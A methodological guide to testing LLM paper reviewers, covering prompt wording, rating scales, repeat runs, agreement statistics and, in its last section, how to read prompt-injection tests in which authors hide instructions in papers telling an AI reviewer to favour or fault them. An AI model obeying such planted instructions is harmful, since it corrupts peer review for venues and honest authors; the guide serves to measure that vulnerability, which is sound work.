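*Reasoning effort* influences how much a model reasons before it answers, but doesn't fix the amount. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically used no reasoning tokens (word fragments) when Leysen and colleagues asked only for a rating, and about 2,100 when they asked for a review first. The tester should therefore log the number of reasoning tokens as well as the setting. Higher effort costs more and may make little difference to the verdicts. Opus 5.5 accepted four of Guo's 24 papers at medium effort and three at the higher setting.

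### The prompt

The test prompt should use the same wording as the deployed reviewer's prompt, including any sentence about how selective the venue is. Such a sentence can change how harshly the reviewer scores papers without making it better at telling strong papers from weak ones. In Guo's summary of *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026), adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt cut the average gap between model and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but raised the rank correlation only from 0.377 to 0.387. A tester who adds an instruction to be harsh that the deployed prompt lacks will therefore underestimate how lenient the deployed reviewer is.

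Official instructions are not neutral either. The ICLR guide that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez put in their prompt asks reviewers to be open-minded about a paper's value to the community. Fichtl and colleagues gave their models the reviewer and area-chair guides, along with the previous year's conference statistics, and the models still rated papers far higher than the human reviewers did. If the deployed reviewer will have such material, the test should include it. If many people will write their own prompts, the tester can run several plausible ones and report the accept share for each.

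A prompt-sensitivity check shows how much the result depends on the prompt's wording. The tester starts from the deployed prompt, writes variants that each change one element, such as the selectivity sentence, the role assigned to the model, or the order of the questions, and runs all the prompts on the same papers. Testing five elements this way takes six prompts, while testing every combination would take 32. This design shows which change moved the accept share, but it can miss elements that matter only in combination. Running the unchanged prompt a second time shows how much of the movement is chance.

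Some elements of the setup are hard to change without changing others. For example, asking Haiku for a written review also made it reason more. Writing a review may also affect the judgment. Opus 4.6 placed Guo's papers at a median percentile of 65 when it gave only estimates, and 55 when it had first written a review and rated the paper.

A finding can hold across prompts even if the accept share does not. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of the same papers in different writing styles, and the direction and significance of every effect stayed the same when they varied the prompt. But a prompt that adds half a point to both versions of a paper can raise both above the accept threshold without changing the difference between them.

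An unnoticed prompt change can also look like random variation. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), which had models label passages in reviews, initially found that agreement between runs was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.09 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The cause turned out to be a change in the prompt between runs.

### The rating scale

ICLR has used at least three rating scales since 2024. The 2026 values are those in *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026).

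| ICLR form | Reject side | Accept side | Ratings next to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1, 3, 5 | 6, 8, 10 | 5 and 6, one point apart |
| 2026 | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 4 and 6, two points apart |
| 2027 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2 and 3, one point apart |

None of these scales has a neutral value, so a reviewer who cannot decide still has to choose a rating that counts as accepting or rejecting the paper. For a model whose scores fall in a narrow range, that choice largely determines the share of papers it accepts.

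On a scale with a neutral value, the tester has to decide instead whether neutral ratings count as acceptances or rejections. If a model gives 30% of papers an accepting rating and 40% a neutral one, its accept share is 70% when neutral ratings count as acceptances and 30% when they don't. The venue's own form is usually the best option, because the human ratings come from it. A finer scale might separate the papers better, but the tester would have no human ratings on it for comparison.

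The tester should write down the accept threshold before the first run. NeurIPS put it at 6 on its ten-point form in 2021, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues put it at 4.5 on theirs, so a rating of 5 is a rejection on the first form and an acceptance on the second. A tester who sets the threshold after seeing the ratings can choose the accept share. Leysen and colleagues used a form with both a rating and a yes-or-no recommendation. With a form like that, the tester should also decide in advance which of the two counts as the reviewer's decision.

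### Invalid and missing ratings

The off-scale ratings in Keuper's test were possible because his output format required only a whole number, although the prompt listed the six permitted values. Restricting the format to those values would prevent such ratings, but it would also hide the model's failure to follow the instructions. The test should use a restricted format only if the deployed reviewer will use one.

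Before the run, the tester should set a rule for invalid ratings that requires keeping the raw answers, reporting how many were invalid, and never rounding silently. For example, the standard rounding function turns a 2.5 into a 2 in Python and a 3 in Excel, and those two ratings give opposite verdicts on the 2027 form.

The tester should then calculate the accept share twice, counting every invalid rating first as a rejection and then as an acceptance. For *n* papers with *a* valid acceptances and *m* invalid ratings:

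lowest accept share = *a* / *n*

highest accept share = (*a* + *m*) / *n*

In Keuper's results, 14% of Llama 3.1's ratings were acceptances and 56% were invalid, so its acceptance rate could be anywhere from 14% to 70%. Since 43% of the human reviews were favourable, we can't tell whether the model was stricter or more lenient than people. For Ministral 8B the range is only 89% to 96%, which is more lenient than people at both ends.

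Missing reviews need the same treatment. In the test by Leysen and colleagues, Google's safety filter blocked every Gemini 4 Argon review of three papers because of an image in the PDF, although two other Google models reviewed the same papers. Three papers out of 150 can shift the accept share by two points at most. In one of Guo's batches, Opus 5.5 returned reviews for only 102 of 119 papers, enough to shift it by 14 points. Losses that sound minor can also add up across runs. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* mentions a "small number" of malformed outputs, but only 76 of its 100 reviews were usable in all three runs.

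The rule should also set a maximum number of retries. The tester should retry only when there is no readable answer, never because a rating looks wrong, and should log the failed attempts.

### Repeated reviews

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a second review of the same paper can give a different rating. If a model accepts a paper in a fraction *p* of runs, two runs reach different verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is about 10% when *p* is 0.95 and 50% when *p* is 0.5, but a single acceptance doesn't show which case applies. In an injection test, if the model rejects the clean paper and then accepts the version with the injection, the injection can seem to have worked even when the model would have accepted the clean paper on a second run.

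In the University of Auckland study *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models review ICLR papers ten times each. Voss (2026) reports in a news article, *56.5% Score Drift*, that the study produced nearly 14,000 reviews and that the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave 56.5% of papers identical scores in all ten runs. The article's headline is therefore wrong, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not drift.

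Ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If all the papers were equally unstable, the model could give 56.5% of them ten identical scores by giving each paper its usual score about 94% of the time, and two runs would agree on roughly nine papers in ten. If the other 43.5% each received one of two scores with equal probability, two runs would agree on 78% of all papers. A changed score changes the verdict only if it crosses the threshold.

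High repeatability isn't necessarily a good sign, because a reviewer that approved every paper would also be perfectly repeatable. When Guo ran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a second time, all 24 ratings from each model stayed the same, but almost all of them were 2s.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review ten papers ten times each, rating them from 1 to 10. The first column of figures below gives the standard deviation of a model's ratings of the same paper. The other two come from their main experiment, in which each model rated two rewritten versions of each of 504 papers, one in English typical of native speakers and one in English typical of non-native speakers. Style did not significantly affect which version scored higher, so most of the changed verdicts probably reflect random variation or incidental wording.

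| Model | Within-paper standard deviation | Mean rating | Papers with different verdicts on the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.5 | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.49 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 | 0.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 6.1 to 6.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 | 22% |

Ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL vary equally from run to run, but Sonnet's average is at the study's threshold of 4.5 and Qwen's is far above it. The standard deviation therefore means little unless the tester also reports how close the ratings are to the threshold.

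The *temperature* setting controls how random the model's output is. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely next token, which makes a test easier to repeat. But chatbots don't normally run at zero, some reasoning models don't let users change the setting, and even at zero, answers can vary slightly with how the provider's servers group requests. The default is the better choice unless the deployed reviewer will run at zero.

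A repeatable rating can also depend on accidents of wording. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) turned off the reviewer's randomness and found that ratings still changed when the researchers altered a paper's text. Papers with low initial ratings tended to gain and those with high ones tended to lose. The study rules out random variation between runs as the cause, but if the original wording had happened to lower some papers' ratings and raise others', almost any rewording would tend to produce this pattern. At temperature zero, ratings would still depend on wording, but repeated runs on the same text would not reveal it.

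Repeat reviews of each paper add little to an average over many papers. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) estimated how rewriting papers changed their ratings, and using three reviews per paper instead of one changed the estimates by only 0.04 points on average. Repeat reviews don't correct leniency either. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate papers five times from their abstracts. With a threshold of 6, its verdicts agreed with the reference hardly better than chance (kappa of about 0.05), however many runs Huang and Zhou averaged.

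Repeated runs show how far to trust the result for a single paper. Across 11,513 papers, Huang and Zhou found that a paper's rating typically varied by only 0.23 points between runs, yet the rankings from two runs correlated at 0.36. The ratings were presumably so close together that small changes reordered the papers.

A reasonable plan is to review every paper once and about thirty randomly chosen papers ten times each. At the list prices that Leysen and colleagues give, a review cost from about 1 cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 29 cents with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 300 reviews of the thirty papers would cost between $4 and $88, and more at higher reasoning effort. If the deployed reviewer averages several runs, each average counts as one review.

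Every repeat needs a fresh session with any response cache turned off. Otherwise the software may return stored answers, which would make the model look perfectly consistent. With the cache bypassed, one model in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated only 71 of its 82 earlier judgments.

### The run sheet

The tester records the configuration on the run sheet and uses it to tell when the baseline has expired. After a minor change, such as a client update, the tester can first rerun the thirty repeated papers. If their accept share changes by more than it did between the original runs, the whole set needs a new baseline. In an injection test, clean and injected reviews should alternate so that an unannounced update affects both.

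| | Freeze before the run | Log with each review | New baseline needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name | Version that answered | Any version change |
| Client | Client version, system prompt, tools, web access | Client version, date and time | A new system prompt or tool; an update that shifts the repeated papers |
| Prompt | Full text, in a numbered file | File number | Any rewording |
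| Form | Permitted ratings, accept threshold, the answer that counts | Raw answer | A new form, scale or threshold |
| Manuscript | Parser and its version, sections included, length limit | Exact file or text sent | A change of parser, sections or limit |
| Settings | Reasoning effort and temperature, or a note that they are defaults | Reasoning tokens | A change in a setting or default |
| Invalid answers | Counting rule and maximum retries | Each failed attempt and its cause | A new output format or retry rule |
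| Repeats | Papers to repeat, number of runs, cache off | Run number and session | A change in how many runs make up one verdict |

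## Computing acceptance, discrimination and uncertainty

After the run, the tester has a rating and a human verdict for every paper. The calculations in this section use an invented sample of 200 random submissions to a venue, which accepted 60 of them and rejected 140. The LLM reviewer gave every paper a valid rating. It accepted 57 of the venue's 60 accepted papers and 126 of the 140 rejected ones.

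| | Venue accepted | Venue rejected | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 57 | 126 | 183 |
| Model rejects | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| All papers | 60 | 140 | 200 |

These counts give eight figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *b* | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Accept share, *s* | 183 / 200 | 91.5% |
| True-accept rate, *T* | 57 / 60 | 95% |
| False-accept rate, *F* | 126 / 140 | 90% |
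| Gap, *T* − *F* | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | (*T* + 1 − *F*) / 2 | 0.525 |
| Accuracy | (57 + 14) / 200 | 35.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.355 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334) | 0.03 |

### What each figure shows and hides

The accept share depends on how strong the papers are. A reviewer that accepted every paper would exceed the true-accept rate of 95%. The false-accept rate is the most direct evidence of leniency because it covers only papers the venue rejected, but accepting 90% of papers at random would produce the same rate.

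The gap between the two rates, which statisticians call Youden's J, is zero for the coin. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain what it means with a rearranged form of the accept-share equation:

*s* = *F* + (*T* − *F*) × *b*

The gap is the slope of this line, so it is the fraction of any real difference between two sets of papers that shows up in the reviewer's accept shares. If the venue would accept 30% of one batch and 50% of another, this model's accept share would rise only from 91.5% to 92.5%.

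Balanced accuracy is the gap rescaled to (1 + gap) / 2, so the coin scores 0.5. Neither figure measures how harsh or lenient a reviewer is. A harsh reviewer that accepted 10% of the venue's accepted papers and 5% of its rejected ones would also have a gap of 0.05 and a balanced accuracy of 0.525. Three of the setups tested for *PaperScorer* accepted 96%, 46% and 33% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but all three had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 52%.

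Accuracy is the share of papers on which the model and the venue agree. The example's 35.5% is very low, since rejecting every paper unread would give 70%. But accuracy depends heavily on the share of papers the venue accepted. If the venue had accepted 140 of the papers and rejected 60, the same true-accept and false-accept rates would give an accuracy of 69.5%. Accuracy can also be higher for the worse of two judges. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that checked 1,000 cases for safety violations, where 8.3% of the cases were violations. The first had an accuracy of 90% and a gap of 0.49, and the second had an accuracy of 85% and a gap of 0.61. The first was more accurate mainly because it flagged fewer cases.

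Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely LLM judges agree with people, gives the formula:

kappa = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.355. *P*ₑ is the agreement that two unrelated reviewers with these accept shares would reach by chance:

*P*ₑ = *s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*) = 0.915 × 0.30 + 0.085 × 0.70 = 0.334

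The result is 0.03, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For comparison, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* gives a kappa of 0.341 between a single human reviewer of an ICLR 2025 submission and the mean of that submission's other reviewers.

Kappa depends on both severity and discrimination, so a low value doesn't show which one caused it. Kappa can also be low when two raters usually agree. In *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), a person and GPT-5 gave the same correctness score 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30 because most scores were near the top of the scale, which made chance agreement high.

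Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it measures agreement between two raters, when the aim is to measure accuracy against the truth. That objection is weaker in peer review, where the venue's decision is itself a fallible judgment. They also object that kappa changes with the base rate, which still holds in peer review and is a good reason not to make kappa the main result.

### The ceiling on discrimination

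A reviewer that accepts nearly everything cannot have a large gap between its true-accept and false-accept rates, however well it understands the papers. To see how large the gap can be, start from the equation for the accept share:

*s* = *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*

Solving for the false-accept rate gives

*F* = (*s* − *bT*) / (1 − *b*)

and subtracting this from *T* gives

*T* − *F* = (*T* − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

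Since *T* cannot exceed 1,

*T* − *F* ≤ (1 − *s*) / (1 − *b*)

In the example, the ceiling is 0.085 / 0.70, or 0.12. The model rejected only 17 papers. Even if the venue had rejected all 17, the model would still have accepted 123 of the 140 papers the venue rejected, and its kappa would have been only 0.08. A kappa of 0.03 is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot rank papers.

At a base rate of 30%, the ceiling falls quickly as the accept share rises:

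| Accept share | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The formula applies when the accept share is at or above the base rate. Below the base rate, the reviewer accepts too few papers to include every paper the venue accepted, and the ceiling is *s* / *b*. A model that accepts 4% of papers at this venue can have a gap of at most 0.13, about the same as one that accepts 91%.

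The ceiling helps interpret studies that publish only an accept share. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of Keuper's ICLR 2024 sample. With a base rate of about 31%, its gap was at most 0.09, whichever papers it rejected. Mistral Medium accepted 99%, so its ceiling is 0.01.

Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 ICLR 2025 papers from their abstracts. Human reviewers had given 140 of them a mean score below the threshold of 6. The published percentages imply that the model rejected six of those 140 and none of the other 92, so its true-accept rate was 100% and its false-accept rate was 95.7%. The gap between the two rates, 0.04, was the largest possible with only six rejections, and kappa was 0.034. All six rejections agreed with the human scores, which suggests that the model's ratings held more information than its verdicts.

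### Measuring the ranking

Threshold-free measures use the ratings themselves, so they can detect that information. The most common is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher rating than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in which the accepted paper scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 1 means that every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini's AUC was 0.682, so an accepted paper scored higher than a rejected one about two times in three, although the model's verdicts hardly separated the two groups.

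The next three reviewers are hypothetical. They rate the same ten papers, four of which the venue accepted, on a scale with a threshold of 6.

| | Ratings of six rejected papers | Ratings of four accepted papers | Accept share | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer E | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 100% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Reviewer F | 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Reviewer G | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

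Reviewers E, F and G all accept every paper, but E ranks the papers almost perfectly. There are 24 pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper. E rates the accepted paper higher in 23 of them and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so E's AUC is 23.5 / 24. F uses only two ratings, a 7 where E gave a 6 and an 8 for everything else. F never rates a rejected paper above an accepted one, but it ties in 16 of the 24 pairs, which lowers its AUC to 16 / 24. G's ratings don't separate accepted papers from rejected ones at all.

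With only accept and reject verdicts, almost every pair is a tie when the reviewer is lenient, and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy. For the 200-paper example, that is 0.525. The ratings behind those verdicts might look like this:

| Rating | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 accepted papers | 3 | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| 140 rejected papers | 14 | 56 | 63 | 7 |

The AUC of these ratings is 0.67. The model therefore ranks papers moderately well, though it accepts 90% of those the venue rejected.

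If ratings are heavily compressed, the tester can also ask the model for a finer estimate, such as the paper's percentile among all submissions. In Guo's test, this helped the two GPT models and Gemini 4 Argon, whose AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.92. If the deployed reviewer will report only a rating, the finer score belongs in a separate row of the results.

Ties can also distort measures that use only the top of the ranking. GPT-4o-mini gave its highest score to 87 of the 232 papers, so its "top 20" depended entirely on how the software ordered those 87. The sorting method Huang and Zhou used happened to select 20 papers whose human scores were all below the threshold. When ties were broken at random, an average of 61% of the top 20 were above the threshold.

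Rank correlation compares the model's ratings with the full range of human ratings instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Spearman's version replaces each rating with its rank, gives tied papers their average rank and correlates the two lists. Noise in the human ratings limits how high the correlation can be. Huang and Zhou estimate the reliability of an ICLR 2025 paper's mean rating at 0.663, where 1 would mean no noise. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation would therefore be at most about 0.81, the square root of 0.663. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.20 across all the submissions, compared with 0.445 between a single human reviewer and the others.

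A significance test cannot replace these measures. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether accepted papers tend to outscore rejected ones by more than chance would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores gave *p* = 0.00002, even though the model was lenient. A small *p*-value shows that a reviewer discriminates to some degree, but not that it discriminates strongly or that its threshold is in the right place.

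AUC and rank correlation also do not measure severity, since adding two points to every rating would change neither. To measure it separately, the tester can report both the accept share and the mean rating gap used by Li and colleagues, which is the average over papers of the model's rating minus the mean human rating. The model's ratings in the example average 7.3. If the human ratings of the same papers averaged 5.2, the gap would be +2.1.

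All measures of discrimination depend on how hard the papers are to tell apart. Huang and Zhou also had GPT-4o-mini compare papers in pairs and turned the results into scores. The difference between the true-accept and false-accept rates was 0.27 on the 232 papers, which they had chosen to cover most of the rating scale evenly, and 0.08 on the full set of ICLR 2025 submissions with decisions. The base rate was almost the same in both, but far more of the papers in the full set were borderline. True-accept and false-accept rates therefore stay the same when the base rate changes only if the mix of papers within the accepted group and within the rejected group also stays the same.

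### Intervals for the rates

Another 200 submissions from the same venue would give somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Textbooks often calculate it as the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but that works badly for rates near 100%. For instance, if the model had accepted all 60 accepted papers, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate *p* in *n* papers, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

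[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 60 acceptances out of 60, the confidence interval runs from 94% to 100%. In the worked example, the intervals are 86.8% to 94.6% for the accept share, 86.3% to 98.3% for the true-accept rate, and 83.9% to 93.9% for the false-accept rate.

The width depends mainly on the number of papers in the relevant group. For a false-accept rate of 90%:

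| Rejected papers | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72.5% to 96.8% | 24 points |
| 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 12 points |
| 400 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 6 points |

Quadrupling the number of papers halves the width of the confidence interval. With 25 rejected papers, the tester cannot tell a model that accepts 75% of them from one that accepts 95%. A hundred rejected papers are enough to show that a model is very lenient, and more mainly help to detect small changes. At a venue that accepts 30% of submissions, a random sample would need about 570 submissions to include 400 rejected papers.

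The gap is less certain than either rate, since it inherits the error of both. Newcombe's method combines the two Wilson intervals:

lower limit = (*T* − *F*) − √( (*T* − *T*low)² + (*F*high − *F*)² )

upper limit = (*T* − *F*) + √( (*T*high − *T*)² + (*F* − *F*low)² )

For the example, this gives an interval of −0.05 to 0.12. It includes zero, so the verdicts alone do not show that the model does better than the weighted coin. The AUC of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.59 to 0.75, which excludes 0.5, so the ratings are good evidence that the model has some ability to rank papers.

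These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which papers happened to be sampled. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini accepted 479 of 500 papers that had been rejected. The Wilson interval for that rate is narrow, from 93.7% to 97.2%, but it doesn't reflect the effect of the low threshold they chose.

### Repeated reviews and paired comparisons

Ten reviews of one paper contain much less information than single reviews of ten papers. Suppose the tester ran the model ten times on each of the 200 papers and the model accepted 91.5% of the time. Treating the 2,000 reviews as independent would give an interval of 90.2% to 92.6%. But if the model always repeated its verdict on a paper, the extra runs would add nothing, and the correct interval would still be 86.8% to 94.6%.

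The solution is to resample papers instead of reviews, a form of the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 200 papers at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. If the sample was stratified, draw the original number from each group.
2. Keep all the reviews of each drawn paper together and average its verdicts into one number between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate the accept share, the gap, the AUC or any other figure from these papers.
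4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Averaging within each paper also keeps the repeated papers from dominating the result. If the tester reviews 170 papers once and 30 papers ten times, the 30 papers supply 300 of the 470 reviews, and an average over reviews would mostly reflect those 30 papers. The bootstrap has the same weakness as the textbook interval when a rate is exactly 100%, so the Wilson interval is better in that case.

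Huang and Zhou caution that resampling papers does not measure run-to-run variation, which is true if the question is how much a second run on the same papers would differ. But the interval for an accept share already includes random variation that affects each paper separately, because that variation adds to the differences between papers. It does not include anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as an unannounced model update.

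A comparison of two models should use the same papers for both and count those on which they disagree. Say a second model accepts 115 of the example's 140 rejected papers, or 82.1%. Its interval of 75.0% to 87.6% overlaps with the first model's, and a test that treated the two as separate samples would give a *p*-value of 0.06. But suppose the first model accepted 13 papers that the second rejected, and the second accepted two that the first rejected. If the models were equally lenient, each of these 15 papers would be equally likely to have been accepted by either model, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would have a probability of 0.007.

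This is the exact McNemar test. *PriorProof* (2026), which measures the novelty of mathematical proofs, used it to compare its method with a language model. The method alone was right in 8 cases and the model alone in 15, which gives a *p*-value of 0.21, so the model's apparent lead could easily be due to chance.

To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two models, the tester can bootstrap the papers and recalculate both models' figures on each draw. Guo did this with 2,000 draws and got an interval of 45 to 58 points for the 52-point fall from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 random submissions.

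### A minimum report

The report below fits in one table but lets a reader recalculate the main results. It uses the worked example, with invented values for the human reviews and the repeated runs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact model version and run sheet |
| Papers | 200, random sample, 30% base rate |
| Reference verdict | Venue's final decision |
| Acceptances | 57 of 60 accepted papers, 126 of 140 rejected papers |
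| Invalid or missing ratings | None |
| Accept share | 91.5% (86.8% to 94.6%) |
| Human reviews on the accept side, same papers | 38% |
| True-accept rate | 95% (86.3% to 98.3%) |
| False-accept rate | 90% (83.9% to 93.9%) |
| Gap | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.12), with a ceiling of 0.12 |
| AUC | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) |
| Ratings given | 5: 17 papers; 6: 68; 8: 93; 10: 22 |
| Repeated papers with more than one verdict | 3 of 30 |
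| Interval methods | Wilson for rates, Newcombe for the gap, bootstrap over papers for AUC |

The four counts matter most, because accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa can all be calculated from them. If the sample was stratified, the report should also give the accept share reweighted to the venue's mix of papers. If some ratings were invalid, it should give the lowest and highest possible accept shares.

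### When to call a reviewer a rubber stamp

No statistical rule determines how lenient a reviewer must be to count as a rubber stamp. The cut-offs in related work are also conventions. *Judge's Verdict* calls a model human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. Guo will treat ratings as uninformative about the ICLR 2027 decisions if their AUC is 0.60 or less and informative if it is 0.70 or more. By that standard, the AUC of 0.71 that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ICLR 2026 decisions would just count as informative, and the 0.67 in the example would fall between the two cut-offs.

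Since any such threshold is arbitrary, the tester should set it before seeing the results. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of LLM judges, preregistered that a change in agreement between the judges would count only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The first condition guards against counting a trivial change in a large sample as a finding, and the second guards against counting a chance result in a small one.

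A rule for identifying rubber-stamp reviewers should use the false-accept rate and the gap rather than the accept share alone, because even a perfect reviewer accepts 90% of papers when 90% deserve acceptance. For example, the tester could call a reviewer a rubber stamp if the lower limit of its false-accept rate is above 80% and the upper limit of its gap is below 0.15. Because of the second condition, the label would not apply to a reviewer that accepts 82% of rejected papers but every accepted one, since its few rejections are reliable.

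The model in the example meets both conditions, with limits of 83.9% and 0.12. If it had accepted the same proportion of only 25 rejected papers, the lower limit would have been 72.5% and the test inconclusive. GPT-4o-mini also meets both conditions on the 232 ICLR papers, although its AUC was 0.682. The label applies to a reviewer's verdicts at a particular threshold, and the reviewer's scores may still rank the papers usefully.

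## Reading an injection test against the baseline

If a reviewer already accepts nearly every paper, an injection can raise its accept rate only slightly. In Keuper's test, Mistral Medium accepted 99% of the papers in the clean run and 100% of the same papers when they contained an instruction to review them favourably, so the injection changed the verdict on roughly one paper in a hundred. The clean run has to come first because an accept rate measured only after injection is not evidence that the attack had an effect.

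### Headroom and two measures of effect

*Headroom* is the fraction of papers that the model rejects in the clean run, or one minus the clean accept share. Only these papers can become acceptances. A tester can measure the effect of an injection in two ways:

change in accept share = injected accept share − clean accept share

flip rate = papers rejected clean and accepted with the injection / papers rejected clean

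The lenient model below is the one from the worked example of 200 papers, and the strict model is also invented.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the clean run | 183 of 200 (91.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Headroom | 17 papers (8.5%) | 180 papers (90%) |
| Accepted with the injection | 200 (100%) | 120 (60%) |
| Change in accept share | +8.5 points | +50 points |
| Flip rate, if no paper moves down | 17 / 17 = 100% | 100 / 180 = 56% |

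The strict model is about six times as vulnerable as the lenient one when vulnerability is measured by the change in accept share. The flip rate reverses that order, because the injection overturned every rejection the lenient model made.

The change in accept share and the flip rate are both correct, but they measure different things. A conference that wants to know how many extra papers would get through if every author cheated needs the change in accept share. The flip rate is the chance that an injection gets a paper accepted that the model would otherwise reject, which is closer to what people mean by a model's susceptibility. It is less certain for a lenient model, which rejects few papers. The Wilson interval for 17 flips out of 17 runs from 82% to 100%. The 17 papers the lenient model rejected are also probably the weakest in the set, while the 180 the strict model rejected include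 many decent ones. To compare the two models fairly, the tester should also calculate both flip rates on the papers that both models rejected.

Comparisons between model versions also need to account for the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of Guo's 183 random submissions, and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. An injection that made both versions accept everything would raise their acceptance rates by 38 and 90 percentage points, so the newer version would look more than twice as vulnerable even though the flip rate would be 100% for both.

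The 56% in the table assumes that no paper moved from acceptance to rejection. If the strict model rejected all 20 papers it had accepted without the injection, it must have accepted 120 of the 180 others, a flip rate of 67%. Injections do sometimes lower a paper's rating. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had three models review 400 conference papers with and without an injection. GPT-4o mini's average rating of the ICLR papers rose from 5.54 to 5.86, but it gave one paper a 1 because it had detected the instruction. Gemini 2.0 Flash's averages hardly changed, which could mean that the injection had no effect or that gains and losses cancelled out. The tester therefore needs both verdicts on each paper as well as the totals.

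### Keuper's results with the headroom added

Keuper also tried an instruction to write an unfavourable review. The flip rates below are calculated from his accept shares, assuming that no paper moved down. They are ranges because he rounds the shares to whole percentages.

| Model | Clean run | Told to favour the paper | Change | Flip rate | Told to fault the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | +1 | 17 to 100% | 0% |
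| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | +1 | 6 to 76% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | +6 | 91 to 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | +5 | 73 to 91% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | +1 | 1 to 17% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | +15 | 97 to 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | +46 | 99 to 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | +3 | 2 to 5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | +2 | 1 to 3% | 17% |
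| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | −1 | | 5% |

For Mistral Medium, rounding makes the flip rate useless. With 1,000 papers, a 99% acceptance rate before the injection could mean 6 to 15 rejections, and a 100% rate afterward could still leave up to 5. The injection may have overturned anywhere from one in six rejections to all of them. For GPT-5-mini, which had about 460 rejections to overturn, rounding hardly matters.

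With the injection, GPT-5-mini's accept share rose by 46 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 6, yet at least 90% of each model's rejections were overturned. The increases differ almost entirely because Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected fewer papers at baseline. A small increase can also occur because the injection overturns few of a model's rejections. Ministral 8B rejected more papers at baseline than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at most 17% of its rejections flipped.

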